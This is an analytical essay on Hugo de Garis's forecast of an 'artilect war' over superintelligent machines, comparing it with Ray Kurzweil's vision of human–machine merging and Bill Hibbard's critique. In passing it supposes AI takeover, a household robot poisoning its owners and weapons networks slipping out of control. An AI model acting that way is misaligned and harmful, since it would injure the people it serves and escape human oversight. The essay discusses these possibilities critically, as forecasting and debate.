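# Hugo de Garis, Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Warwick on merging with machines

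## The three men and de Garis's prediction of war

Hugo de Garis, Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Warwick are technologists who became known in the 1990s and after for arguing that machines will become more intelligent than humans. All three expected this to happen in the 21st century. They disagree about whether people can avoid the worst consequences by merging with the machines.

De Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, spent his research career trying to build artificial brains. He trained in mathematics and theoretical physics, got bored with computing jobs in industry, and at forty went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He used simulated evolution to design neural networks (webs of simulated brain cells). He generated a hundred at random, measured how far each could make a pair of stick legs walk, bred from the best and repeated the process. From 1993 he worked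 in Kyoto on moving this process onto chips that software can rewire, and he announced plans for a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. That year, *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described one of 75 million, meant to control a robot kitten. Michael Korkin was the engineer who built the hardware. De Garis later taught in Utah and in China, and retired in 2010.

Kurzweil is an American inventor who became known for electronic keyboards and machines that read print aloud to blind people. He then turned to forecasting, and in his books he projects the growth of computing power decades ahead. He expects people to merge with machine intelligence gradually.

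Warwick was for many years professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, at the University of Reading in England. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, he argued that intelligent machines would probably take over and that people might be unable to stop them. He later had electronics implanted in his arm.

Kurzweil thinks that if everyone becomes part machine, there will no longer be two sides to fight about machines. Warwick recommends upgrading as the way to avoid being left behind. De Garis thinks merging would make a war more likely, for reasons that depend on his account of the war itself.

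### Who would fight

De Garis developed the idea over almost twenty years. He first sketched it in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay written in May 1989. A long online draft, *The Artilect War* (2001), followed. The printed book of the same name came out in 2005, and a short conference paper, also called *The Artilect War* (2008), restated the argument. The draft is four years older than the book, so a passage in one may not appear in the other.

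De Garis uses "artilect", his contraction of "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. In the 2008 *Artilect War* paper, he estimates the difference by comparing switching speeds. He credits the brain with 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that signal about ten times a second, which makes 10^16 bits per second. A handheld object that stored one bit on every atom and flipped each in a quadrillionth of a second would manage about 10^40 bits per second, or a trillion trillion (10^24) times the brain's rate. De Garis concedes that speed alone does not make a mind, but he expects neuroscience to supply the rest.

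Cosmists want artilects built despite the risk that artilects destroy humanity. Their name comes from their cosmic perspective. The fate of one species on one planet looks small to them next to billions of galaxies, and building a higher form of being looks like a religious duty. Terrans, whose name comes from the Latin for earth, oppose building artilects and would in the end fight to prevent it. For them, it is enough that nobody can rule out artilects turning on humanity, because the only sure way to eliminate that risk is never to build them.

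Members of the third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains. The 1990 essay has only Cosmists and "Terras", as de Garis then called the other side. By 2001 he had included the Cyborgs, though he still mostly discussed the original two camps.

### How it would start

The sequence de Garis predicts begins with household robots that clean, teach and make conversation. They sell so well that the world economy comes to depend on them. Armies want more intelligent machines too, since neither the United States nor China will risk letting the other get ahead. Each year's model is a little more intelligent than the last, and owners who used to joke about their robots begin to ask how intelligent the makers intend them to become.

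In the 2008 version, alarm then quickly grows into panic, and political parties form around the three positions. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and arsonists and saboteurs attack robot factories. Ordinary humans will have no chance against artilects or advanced Cyborgs once these exist, so the Terrans must act while their enemies are still only human. They seize the world government that de Garis thinks likely by mid-century and start a purge intended to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have followed the Terrans' reasoning and armed themselves, and when they strike back, the artilect war begins.

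Political scientists would call this a preventive war, one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. This is the best part of the argument because neither side has to be mad or wicked. Each has reason to arm as soon as it understands the other's position.

De Garis describes a quite different route to war in the 2001 draft. He accepts that people are very adaptable and will put up with increasingly clever machines as long as nobody gets hurt, so something has to go wrong first. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or a network of weapons might slip out of control. After one or more such incidents, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on making robots (he suggests Japan) hold out for a while, but in time probably every government sides with the Terrans. The Cosmists go underground, then leave the planet.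 A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid under cover of a mining company and start building artilects. They also develop a weapon, perhaps an engineered plague, to hold off the earth, but the Terrans eventually find out.

De Garis labels this part speculation and invites readers to write a better scenario, because he thinks most scenarios end the same way. It is not obvious that they do. In his 2008 version, the Terrans hold world power and attack an enemy living among them. In his 2001 version, two armed camps face each other across millions of kilometres, each able to do the other terrible harm, and de Garis compares them to the United States and the Soviet Union in their nuclear stand-off. That stand-off lasted some forty years and ended without the war people feared. He expects worse this time because the survival of the species is at stake and the hatred will be greater, which may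 be right, but such a high stake is also a reason for caution.

In every version of the war, two groups of humans fight each other over machines. When Bruno Bayley interviewed him for *Vice*, de Garis rejected "the Terminator scenario" because people would become frightened and organise long before the machines were clever enough to fight them. Warwick seems to have read him differently. Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, a weak source because fans edit it, quotes Warwick calling the prediction a "hellish nightmare" of the kind shown in the *Terminator* films. De Garis calls a conflict between a species and the artilects it has made a "species dominance war". Humans would have no chance of winning such a war, which is why his Terrans would rather fight the Cosmists first, at roughly even odds.

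De Garis's prediction of war depends on the length of what he calls the "climbing time", the years between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth. He concedes that if it lasts less than about five years, the quarrel will not have time to become a war, and people will face artilects before they have settled it. In 2001 he guessed that it would last ten years or more and start no earlier than 2030, because he assumed that engineers would have to copy the human brain piece by piece.

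The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later co-edited the proceedings in which the 2008 paper appeared, was an early doubter. In his undated profile *Hugo de Garis*, he admires the brain-building machine but finds the politics much less convincing than the science. If another world war comes, which he doubts, he expects it to be about religion, money and national pride. He does think the quarrel between enthusiasts and opponents of AI will be huge, but mixed up with all the older ones. De Garis's own scenario gives Goertzel some support. The countries that resist the ban in the 2001 draft want to protect their exports, and the armies that fund artilects want to keep up with a rival, so neither group acts from Cosmist motives.

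### Where the billions come from

De Garis calls deaths in the billions "gigadeath", a figure he gets by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars. The graph in the 2008 paper shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The artilect war comes last, late in this century, and is marked "Billions".

De Garis's prediction of "billions" of deaths follows from his numbers. An exponential curve can be drawn through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, with each war placed at its midpoint, and extended to 2080. It gives about 3 billion dead if the Second World War killed 50 million people, and about 12 billion if it killed 100 million. The higher figure is more people than the United Nations expects to be alive then. The First World War falls quite close to the lower curve.

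Still, three data points are very few, and he picked them because they were enormous. The lower curve also implies that a major war fought today would kill around 600 million people. Nuclear arsenals make that imaginable, but nobody has fought such a war in the eighty years since 1945. One common explanation is that governments fear these arsenals, so the weapons that would make a war deadlier may well also make it less likely.

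More importantly, the curve shows how deadly a war would be, not how likely it is. De Garis describes gigadeath as the characteristic toll of *any* major war late in the century. If that is right, a war over Taiwan or water would be just as deadly as one over artilects. Any reason to expect a war over artilects in particular has to come from the political story.

### The show of hands

De Garis's other evidence comes from votes at the end of his lectures, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but he reports that usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. He found this depressing because he thought an evenly split population was likely to fight more bitterly.

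The result is interesting but poorly measured. De Garis does not give the number of lectures, head counts or a breakdown by country. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, and they voted just after a gifted speaker described how magnificent those machines might be. Raising a hand also committed them to nothing. A random sample of the public would fix the self-selection but not the lack of commitment.

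Pollsters tend to ask milder questions about AI than de Garis does, such as whether it worries people, whether it is developing too fast, and whether governments should regulate it. De Garis asks for a yes or no on superhuman machines, given the risk of human extinction. Wanting AI slowed or even stopped does not make someone a Terran in his sense, because a Terran is ultimately prepared to kill for that goal. His forecast depends on that willingness, which neither his vote nor the usual poll measures.

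De Garis himself does not rely on the even split. Elsewhere in the 2001 draft he says his "gut feeling" is that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear is stronger than curiosity. The two claims are compatible if opinion starts out even and then shifts as the machines improve, but in that case we can learn little from the votes about the sides in the eventual war. His asteroid scenario needs only a few hundred Cosmists, provided they are rich, brilliant and well armed, and it would run in much the same way if 95 per cent of humanity opposed them.

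### A Cosmist who raises the alarm

De Garis was building early versions of the machines he warned about, and people regularly asked him why he did not stop. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing, until friends told him it was hypocritical to demand that humanity choose when he would not. He then made a choice, writing in the 2001 draft "Publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist."

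De Garis explains the Cosmist half with a story. A powerful alien visits the earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so they can never evolve into anything larger. Plants, animals and people, including Beethoven, never appear. De Garis thinks this would be a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was bad for a great many bacteria, and he thinks a permanent ban on artilects would be the same kind of tragedy. An obvious Terran reply is that bacteria had no grandchildren they loved and no say in the matter.

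De Garis's Terran sympathies are more personal. His second wife's mother was gassed at Auschwitz, and he writes that the thought of history remembering him as the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. He says he feels "schizophrenic" about the question.

De Garis defends continuing his research partly on practical grounds. In 2001 he believed that human-level machines were decades off, that the robots in between would free people from dull and dangerous work, and that only a police state could stop the research. He thought he owed the public a warning early enough for it to decide for itself what to do, including whether to stop people like him. He saw that the warning might bring the war closer by giving the Terrans their cause. He answers, as a Terran would, that humanity would have a better chance of surviving a war among humans than an attack by artilects.

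De Garis also asks himself whether he would continue if he were *certain* that billions of people would die as a result. He writes that his cold Cosmist side would go ahead, while his human side finds the idea "totally repulsive". He does not resolve the dilemma and says he will have to learn to live with it.

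## Why de Garis thinks merging would not prevent the war

Readers of de Garis's early essays kept emailing him to suggest that people could avoid the war by adding machine parts to their own brains. They would gradually become artilects themselves, and nobody would be left to fight over whether to build them. In the 2001 draft, de Garis calls this naive. He argues that people will not all change at the same speed, and that those who do change will soon be machines in all but appearance. The Terrans will therefore hate them as they hate artilects, and will trust them even less because they look human. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that the more Cyborgs people see around them, the sooner the Terrans will attack.

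### Why everyone would have to change together

De Garis thinks merging could prevent the war only if "the whole of humanity made the transition" at the same rate, which he thinks obviously will not happen. One reason is that rich countries will be able to afford the change before poor ones, but he gives more weight to disgust.

De Garis uses genetic engineering to explain the disgust. He expects most parents to welcome the removal of genes for disease, and would not be surprised if governments made it compulsory. He expects some parents to order taller or cleverer children too. But a child with an IQ of 220, more than a hundred points above its parents, could barely talk to them, and he thinks evolution has given people a horror of offspring too unlike themselves. So most families would stay within roughly the present human range. A brain implant would take a child far outside that range.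 It would also be easy to hide, and he admits that injecting a cubic millimetre of material that wired itself into the brain might win over people who would never accept a swollen skull.

It would be very hard for everyone to change at the same rate, and peace does not usually require it. People took up writing, vaccination and computers at widely different times, and the late adopters did not generally declare war on the early ones. The spread of guns is less reassuring, because peoples who got them late often lost their land to peoples who had them early. The risk of war depends on whether the gap is wide enough for those behind to fear for their lives.

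De Garis may not need the strong version. The podcast host Danaylov (2012), introducing an interview with him in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, said only that a "sizable proportion" of humanity would refuse to become cyborgs. That many people could fight a war. They would still need a gap frightening enough to fight over, and de Garis derives one from a calculation.

### How much of a Cyborg would still be human

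De Garis starts from his estimate that the brain handles 10^16 bits per second. He then imagines adding a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain, small enough to need almost no extra skull. He credits this with nearly 10^24 atoms, each storing one bit and switching in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second:

10^24 × 10^15 = 10^39 bits per second

The human part would then do about one part in 10^23 of the processing. De Garis rounds this to a trillionth of a trillionth and concludes that the Cyborg is already an artilect.

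Using less material would barely increase the human share. A cubic millimetre, a few thousand times smaller, would process about 10^36 bits per second, so the human share would still be only about one part in 10^20.

De Garis has given different figures for how far a grain of sand could outdo the brain. *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), a blog report on one of his essays, quotes him as saying that a cubic millimetre of sand could do so by a factor of a quintillion, or 10^18. He told transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, that humanity would be "drowned" rather than augmented. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he told Bayley the advantage was "a billion or something". A cubic millimetre of quartz holds about 8 × 10^19 atoms, which makes the quintillion roughly right and the 2001 figure too high. Even at a billion to one,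 the human share would be negligible.

De Garis's hardware forecast is more doubtful. He extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, and expected memory to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. Physicists have since stored bits on single atoms in the laboratory, at temperatures near absolute zero, but no computer memory on sale in 2026 comes close. The missed date does little to weaken his prediction of a war, which he places in the late 21st century.

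In the 2008 paper, de Garis warns that ordinary circuits on this scale would get so hot that they would explode. He therefore relies on reversible computing, which never erases information and so, in principle, gives off no heat. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. An implant that erased 10^39 bits a second would therefore give off at least about 3 × 10^18 watts, more than ten times the sunlight that falls on the earth.

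If the implant instead had to run on 20 watts, about what the brain uses, it could erase some 7 × 10^21 bits a second at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. That is still several hundred thousand times the brain's rate on de Garis's count, so his conclusion would still hold in a weaker form. But today's chips use many thousands of times more energy than the minimum, and an implant built like them would lose most of its advantage. The "artilect in human disguise" needs reversible computing that works at atomic scale inside a living head, and nobody knows how to build that.

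De Garis also calls a huge bit rate necessary "but not sufficient" for intelligence in his essay *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), and in the 2008 paper he notes that the best supercomputers had almost reached the brain's 10^16 bits per second while remaining far from intelligent by human standards. If a machine can match the brain's bit rate and have almost no mind, we can infer little about an implant's share of the thinking from its share of the switching. The implant might handle memory and arithmetic while the original brain, doing a tiny fraction of the switching, still determined what the cyborg wanted.

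De Garis assumes that the machine part of a merged person would have its own desires. He imagines it growing frustrated with human life, seeing no point in thinking human thoughts, and wanting to exchange the human body for one that could leave the planet. He is describing a second mind inside a person, but people who hope to merge expect their own mind to grow, and the arithmetic is consistent with both possibilities.

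De Garis also applies the calculation to a young mother who adds a grain of sugar's worth of this circuitry to her newborn's brain. The baby looks the same, but it now uses only about a trillionth of its mental capacity for human thoughts and the rest for artilect thoughts, "whatever they are". De Garis writes that she has in effect "killed" her baby. In *The Coming Artilect War*, he changes the sugar to sand and adds older parents who watch their grown children become cyborgs and feel that they have lost them.

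The story is persuasive partly because a newborn has no memories or character for the machine part to join and cannot consent to the change. The people who want to merge are mostly adults, who would add a little at a time and could describe the experience. If most mothers find the idea as repellent as de Garis expects, few will do it. He could fairly answer that a handful of such babies would be enough to frighten everyone else.

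### Why the Terrans would strike sooner

De Garis's Terrans see no important difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, since either could exterminate humanity. Cyborgs who look human make Terrans more fearful, because Terrans cannot recognise them at a distance and so have to suspect everyone. De Garis expects Terrans to banish Cyborgs from their communities. He also imagines them scanning the brains of people who try to leave the earth, and perhaps immediately killing any Cyborgs they find. He expects the rejected Cyborgs to move towards the Cosmists, though he suspects that some Cosmists will become Terrans once they have met real Cyborgs.

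According to *The Coming Artilect War*, Kurzweil expects any war between Terrans and the other camps to end quickly, because the more intelligent side would win without effort. De Garis accepts this if the Terrans wait, but he infers that they will strike earlier, during a "window of opportunity" when the two sides are still about equally intelligent. As the Terrans saw more Cyborgs in the street, they would realize that the window was closing.

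This is hard to reconcile with something de Garis concedes elsewhere. Answering a reader who thought he had neglected the Cyborgs, he grants that there will be a transition during which the human and machine parts contribute comparable amounts to a Cyborg's performance. He agrees that it makes sense to tell Cyborgs and artilects apart in that period. But that is also when the Terrans could still win, since they will have lost by the time the Cyborgs are almost wholly machine. The Cyborgs they would be killing would therefore be largely human, and some would be the Terrans' own children.

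De Garis could reply that the Terrans will act on what Cyborgs are about to become, which is how people who start preventive wars reason. He could also say that the transition will be brief, since by his figures a single cubic millimetre takes a person far past the human range. But a brief transition leaves little time to organise a worldwide coup. He needs the transition to last long enough for a war but not so long that people get used to Cyborgs, and his calculation does not show how long it will last.

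Invisible Cyborgs would also complicate a first strike. The Terrans could not count them, so they could not know whether it was still early enough to strike, and they could not be confident of finding them all. A purge that missed the most capable Cyborgs would leave the Terrans with very dangerous enemies. This risk might make some Terrans strike earlier, while Cyborgs were few, but it might equally persuade others to come to terms. Terrans could also become Cyborgs themselves, but de Garis expects most of them to find this too repellent to consider.

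### The peaceful endings he considered

Some of his correspondents thought that people and artilects could get along. One pointed out that humans evolved past apes without feeling any need to exterminate them. De Garis answered that people butcher cows and pigs without much thought, and that nobody could be certain artilects would be kinder. Their makers would have to evolve the circuits by trial and error, as he did with his own, and would not understand the result well enough to predict its behaviour. Another correspondent, who had heard him lecture in Melbourne, expected artilects and people to blend until having a human body no longer seemed very important to being human. De Garis replied that he saw only "distrust, hatred, and in the longer term, war."

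De Garis's argument depends on Terran leaders refusing any risk that artilects might be hostile, whether or not they would be. He says such leaders will hope for the best and plan for the worst. Yet in the same chapter he says the chance of artilects deciding to exterminate humanity "may be remote". A leader who compared that chance with roughly even odds of losing a war that kills billions might well prefer the remote chance of extinction. Extinction would be worse than billions of deaths because it also rules out every later generation, so a leader who gives those generations enough weight could still choose war. But governments have accepted some risk of catastrophe by keeping nuclear arsenals for decades.

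De Garis had told the transhumanists that Terran politicians would outlaw artilects whatever safety researchers promised. *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* calls this by far his weakest argument, because someone, somewhere, would build them anyway. His own story of Cosmists hiding on an asteroid seems to support that objection.

De Garis looked hard for ways the conflict could end without a catastrophe. The 2001 draft lists eight, and he asks readers to send him any better ones so that he can sleep at night. In four, the Cosmists go into deep space, where they die out or build artilects that fly away, kill one another, or fall victim to even greater artilects from elsewhere. In the four set on earth, the Terrans win quickly and with few losses, Cosmism dies out because it is unpopular, people get used to artilects that eventually leave, or everyone becomes a Cyborg.

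De Garis dismisses some of these in a few lines. He cannot see Cosmism fading away, because a few hundred devoted Cosmists could keep the project going. He cannot see an easy Terran victory either, because both camps will have time to arm. Although he reports finding no realistic escape, he comes quite close to accepting two. He calls the ending in which people adapt and the artilects depart "definitely a plausible scenario", and rejects it only because Terran leaders would not allow the gamble. He also says that the ending in which the Cosmists' artilects fly off into the galaxy "might just be the one that happens", but then decides that billions of clever people on earth would eventually build a missile fast enough to catch the fleeing Cosmists.

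De Garis also hesitates over universal merging. In the introduction, he treats the idea that everyone will change at the same rate as obviously wrong, but by the last full chapter he finds the scenario in which no humans remain to be Terrans "harder to judge". He now expects millions of people, perhaps billions, to experiment with becoming cyborgs as the technology improves and they see their friends benefit. He thinks many will also want copies of their minds running on computers, as a kind of immortality, and that Terrans may find these copies less alien than pure artilects if the human part dominates.

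De Garis still objects that millions will refuse, that rich countries will move faster than poor ones, and that a mixed population will be frightened. The first two points seem sound. The disagreement is over the third, because merging could prevent a war without converting every Terran. It would be enough if the remaining Terrans were too few to fight, or too fond of their altered friends and relatives to want to.

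### Climbing time and the pace of AI in 2026

De Garis's argument assumes that machines will improve slowly enough for people to take sides. One reader objected that if electronic brains improve exponentially, everyone will find out whether the machines are hostile before the Terrans and Cosmists have finished arguing. De Garis says this objection made him think more than any other. He accepts its logic, so his prediction depends on a long climbing time.

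De Garis thought the public and governments would need five to ten years to start acting once they saw real intelligence in household products, and he expected them to have decades. Nobody in 2001 knew what a thought was or how memory worked, and in one passage he estimated that it would take at least fifty years for anyone to begin making real progress on artificial brains. But he admitted that he might be wrong, and that if only a few pieces of the puzzle were needed, artilects could accelerate out of human control "in seconds".

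De Garis was wrong to suppose that engineers would have to copy the brain. The AI systems of 2026 learn from huge amounts of text and other data, using networks that resemble the brain only loosely, and their makers did not wait for neuroscience to explain human thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. The doubling time in Moore's law, which so impressed de Garis, is about eighteen months. The best model at the time of the paper managed tasks of about an hour. By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

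METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its curve does not measure climbing time directly and cannot show when machine intelligence will take off by itself. But it does make a climb of decades seem unlikely. If the chatbots that reached the public in late 2022 were the first signs of real intelligence, the climb has already lasted four years. A take-off before the end of 2027 would fall within the five years that de Garis considered too short for an artilect war, while one after 2032 would allow the decade that he considered long enough.

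The pace also affects whether there will be any Cyborgs. De Garis's Cyborgs need atomic-scale material that wires itself into a living brain, and nobody has yet made such material. If machines become far more intelligent than people before such implants exist, the merging he describes will come too late to calm or provoke the Terrans, and any war would have to be about the machines alone.

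## Kurzweil's reply that people and machines will become one

Kurzweil thinks the camps in de Garis's war will never properly form, because most people will already have machine intelligence in their heads by the time it is powerful enough to frighten them. He has described this merger in three books over 25 years. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. Some people would have brain implants, and many more would exist only as software.

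In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil brought the transformation forward to 2045 and proposed a different method. Billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. They would also let people communicate directly from brain to brain. He expected human thinking to become mostly nonbiological in the 2030s.

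In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil now places much of the new brain outside the skull. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain where he thinks reasoning happens, to layers of virtual neurons running on remote computers. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that the neocortex is organised like a pyramid, so its small top level is a good place to connect. He described his phone as a clumsy early version of this connection. He said that existing implants such as Neuralink's carry information too slowly.

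The date of 2045 comes from the price of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the steps. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. By the early 2030s he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000:

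10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second

One year's purchases would then match the computing power of the whole human race. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so the same trillion dollars would then buy a billion times that power.

This calculation gives a date for enormous amounts of machine intelligence, but Kurzweil has to assume separately that people will have connected their brains to computers by then. His forecasts for machine intelligence have held up much better than his forecasts for people merging with it. When he first gave the date of 2029, AI experts polled at a Stanford conference guessed a hundred years on average. By 2024, he could point out that some forecasters expected it sooner than he did. But he also expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and as of 2026 nobody has nanobots in their brain.

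### The same numbers as de Garis

Kurzweil accepts that the machine part of a merged person will do nearly all the thinking. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the 2005 book, he reasons that biological intelligence is more or less fixed while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. If the two parts started equal, the biological share would fall to about 0.1 per cent after ten years and to about a millionth after twenty. In the 2024 book, he expects the machine part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time people connect their brains in the 2030s. He expects their minds to be many millions of times larger by 2045.

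Kurzweil expects nonbiological intelligence to be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century, the same ratio de Garis gives for an artilect. Both start from 10^16 operations per second for a human brain, though Kurzweil counts calculations and de Garis counts bits.

Kurzweil and de Garis differ hugely on how much a small implant could do. Kurzweil estimates that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would have a hundred million times the power of a brain, or about 6,000 brains per cubic millimetre. De Garis's figures give about 10^20 for the same volume. The difference hardly affects the argument, because even on Kurzweil's figure, a person with one cubic millimetre of the material would do less than 0.02 per cent of their thinking biologically.

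De Garis concludes that such a person has gone and an artilect has taken their place, while Kurzweil concludes that the person has grown. He writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", and he defines humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. On that definition, someone who is 99.98 per cent machine is as human as anyone. But a Terran could not use either this definition or de Garis's percentages to judge whether the neighbour is dangerous.

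### Whose values the machines would have

To reassure people about advanced AI, Kurzweil says that "it will reflect our values because it will be us." He argues that if AI grows inside human bodies and brains, it will not be a rival population with interests of its own.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who also expected superhuman machines, objected to this reply in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005). He asked, "But which of us?" and answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful, with everyone else following later "if they allow it". He pointed out that nuclear weapons are also in the hands of "us", and nobody thinks that makes regulation unnecessary. Kurzweil had recommended an open free market as the best way to give AI human values. Yet the same year, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* against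 publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which Hibbard considered less dangerous than AI.

Hibbard developed the point in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He granted that intelligent machines will serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". People are born with roughly similar brains, but manufactured brains could come in a wide range of sizes, as other products do. If brain size depended on wealth, and wealth on intelligence, the poorest people could never catch up. The most intelligent minds would speak languages that ordinary people could not learn. The law already gives children and animals different rights from adults, and Hibbard feared that it might come to treat ordinary people similarly.

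Hibbard was arguing for regulation and public debate, and did not predict a war. But his objection to Kurzweil's reply is stronger than de Garis's, because it holds even if human values would survive in a mind that is almost all machine, which de Garis has to disprove. People with human values have fought every war in history, so a Terran could reasonably fear a neighbour who had kept ordinary human ambition and become thousands of times more capable.

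Kurzweil concedes some of this. He writes that the Singularity will "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations". Asked what would protect people from a hostile AI, he says it would have to be a more intelligent one. That is sensible, but it means that some AI may not be part of us or act in our interests.

Kurzweil also argues that merged people would leave everyone else in peace because doing so would take almost none of their resources. The earth's biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, and looking after unenhanced humans would take only a trivial part of the new intelligence. He expects this intelligence to revere its biological origins, much as people now try to preserve the rain forest. In the imaginary conversation that ends the chapter, Molly replies that people have not done a wonderful job with the rain forest, and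 the machine-breaker Ned Ludd expects humans to end up as pets. Kurzweil deserves credit for writing these objections himself, but he does not really answer them. Kindness is easier to count on when it takes little from those who give it, but the unenhanced would have no way to insist on it.

### Whether a person survives gradual change

De Garis's charge that a Cyborg is an artilect in disguise would fail if the original person were still there. Kurzweil argues that the person would still be there if the change were gradual. The body constantly replaces its own material, and nobody thinks a person dies when this happens. He compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water keeps changing. If surgeons replaced a small piece of your brain with a device that did the same job, you would still be you. They could then go on replacing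 pieces, and he sees no point at which you would stop existing.

Kurzweil noticed a difficulty with this. If someone copied your brain into a machine while you slept, you would wake up in your old body, and the copy would seem to be somebody else. But replacing your brain gradually could produce exactly the same machine. He still thinks gradual replacement preserves the person, since the body naturally replaces its own parts the same way.

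The argument is fairly persuasive when a device replaces a lost piece of brain, because the person's abilities stay the same. But the merging Kurzweil describes mostly adds abilities. It would connect a brain to something with thousands of times its capacity, and that change may come in one large step. Kurzweil could reply that phones have already begun the process, since he says his own makes him much smarter. But a phone's owner can put it down, and Kurzweil admits that he constantly misplaces his.

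Small steps can also add up to a big change. De Garis could accept that each month's Cyborg is the same person as last month's and still say that the last one is nothing like the first. But a baby also grows into a very different adult, and parents do not usually describe that as the baby's death.

Timing probably matters more than the metaphysics. If the machine part doubles every year, a 30-year-old whose human and machine parts are equal will be 50 by the time the machine part is a million times larger. Friends and family would know that person throughout. De Garis's example of a newborn with a grain of circuitry in its brain leaves out that shared history. If families still recognised one another, fewer would feel the grief that de Garis expects to turn parents into Terrans, though Terrans who feared what Cyborgs could do would be just as afraid.

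### How many people would refuse

Kurzweil's most direct answer to the prediction of war is that people will merge with machines, leaving hardly anyone to fight it. He expects this to happen through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope", rather than through a single choice between staying human and becoming machines. People will take each step because it meets some ordinary need. People objected to the plough too, he says, and others used it anyway. In *Transhumanism* (2014), Kris Notaro makes a similar case against de Garis. People already change their brains with caffeine and antidepressants, and Notaro thinks most may come to regard a wireless link to a computer as normal.

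De Garis's main objection is that people will not all change at the same rate. Kurzweil's answer rests on falling prices. He wrote in 2005 that the price of information technology halves every year, so an enhancement that cost $100,000 at first would cost about $100 ten years later. He put the lag between early adopters and everyone else at about a decade, and expected it to shrink to two or three years by around 2025. If the machine part of a mind doubles in power every year, a ten-year lag leaves late adopters about a thousand times behind, but a lag of two or three years leaves them only four to eight times behind. So if he is right about the lag, the gap between rich and poor countries need not be as frightening as de Garis imagines. It would be much larger if surgery or medical supervision kept the price up, since neither gets cheaper as quickly as chips.

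A short lag does not help people who refuse enhancement altogether, because they fall further behind every year. Kurzweil acknowledges that some people will want to remain "unenhanced" and also keep their place at the top of "the intellectual food chain", which describes a Terran quite well. As Hibbard notes, Kurzweil also quotes Leon Fuerth, Vice President Al Gore's former national security adviser, in the same book. Fuerth predicted that most Americans would not "simply sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into paradise.

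Even if 90 per cent of eight billion people merged with machines, 800 million would not, which is more than twice the population of the United States. At 99 per cent, there would still be 80 million. Even 90 per cent is optimistic for any technology. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks internet use, estimated that more than two billion people were still offline in 2025, over thirty years after the web opened to the public. Most of them had not refused the internet on principle, so people left out of merging in the same way would not necessarily be Terrans, but they would be unenhanced in a world run by the enhanced.

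Surveys suggest that many people would refuse, at least at first. When the Pew Research Center asked about 10,000 American adults in November 2021, 20 per cent said they would want a computer chip in the brain that let them process information much faster and more accurately, and 78 per cent said they would not. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. In Pew's 2016 survey, 32 per cent wanted a brain chip and 66 per cent did not, but the questions differed enough that the fall may not be real.

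These answers show little enthusiasm, but they do not refute Kurzweil. The people surveyed were judging a brain implant that nobody could buy and that none of their friends had. About half of those in the 2021 survey said the chip would be more acceptable if it did not require surgery, and Kurzweil expects the technology to become less intrusive. But his small steps must include letting a machine into the brain, and most Americans say they would not take that step.

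Whether the refusers would fight depends on what they want. The Amish, several hundred thousand North Americans who reject much modern technology, live peacefully among neighbours who use it. But the Amish are pacifists, and they do not fear that their neighbours' technology might exterminate them. De Garis's Terrans would have that fear, and Kurzweil would not calm them with his claim that the civilization with the best technology, which he equates with the more intelligent one, has historically won.

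Kurzweil's reply also depends on what the refusers could do. He expects the enhanced to win any war easily, but he also warns that a terrorist could use ordinary biotechnology to make a deadly, slow-acting virus, and that the tools for this are more widely available than those for an atomic bomb. If so, a few thousand Terrans might be enough to kill a great many people, and reducing their number would not remove the danger, as the reply requires it to. However, they would need either a weapon that spared their own side or a willingness to die with everyone else.

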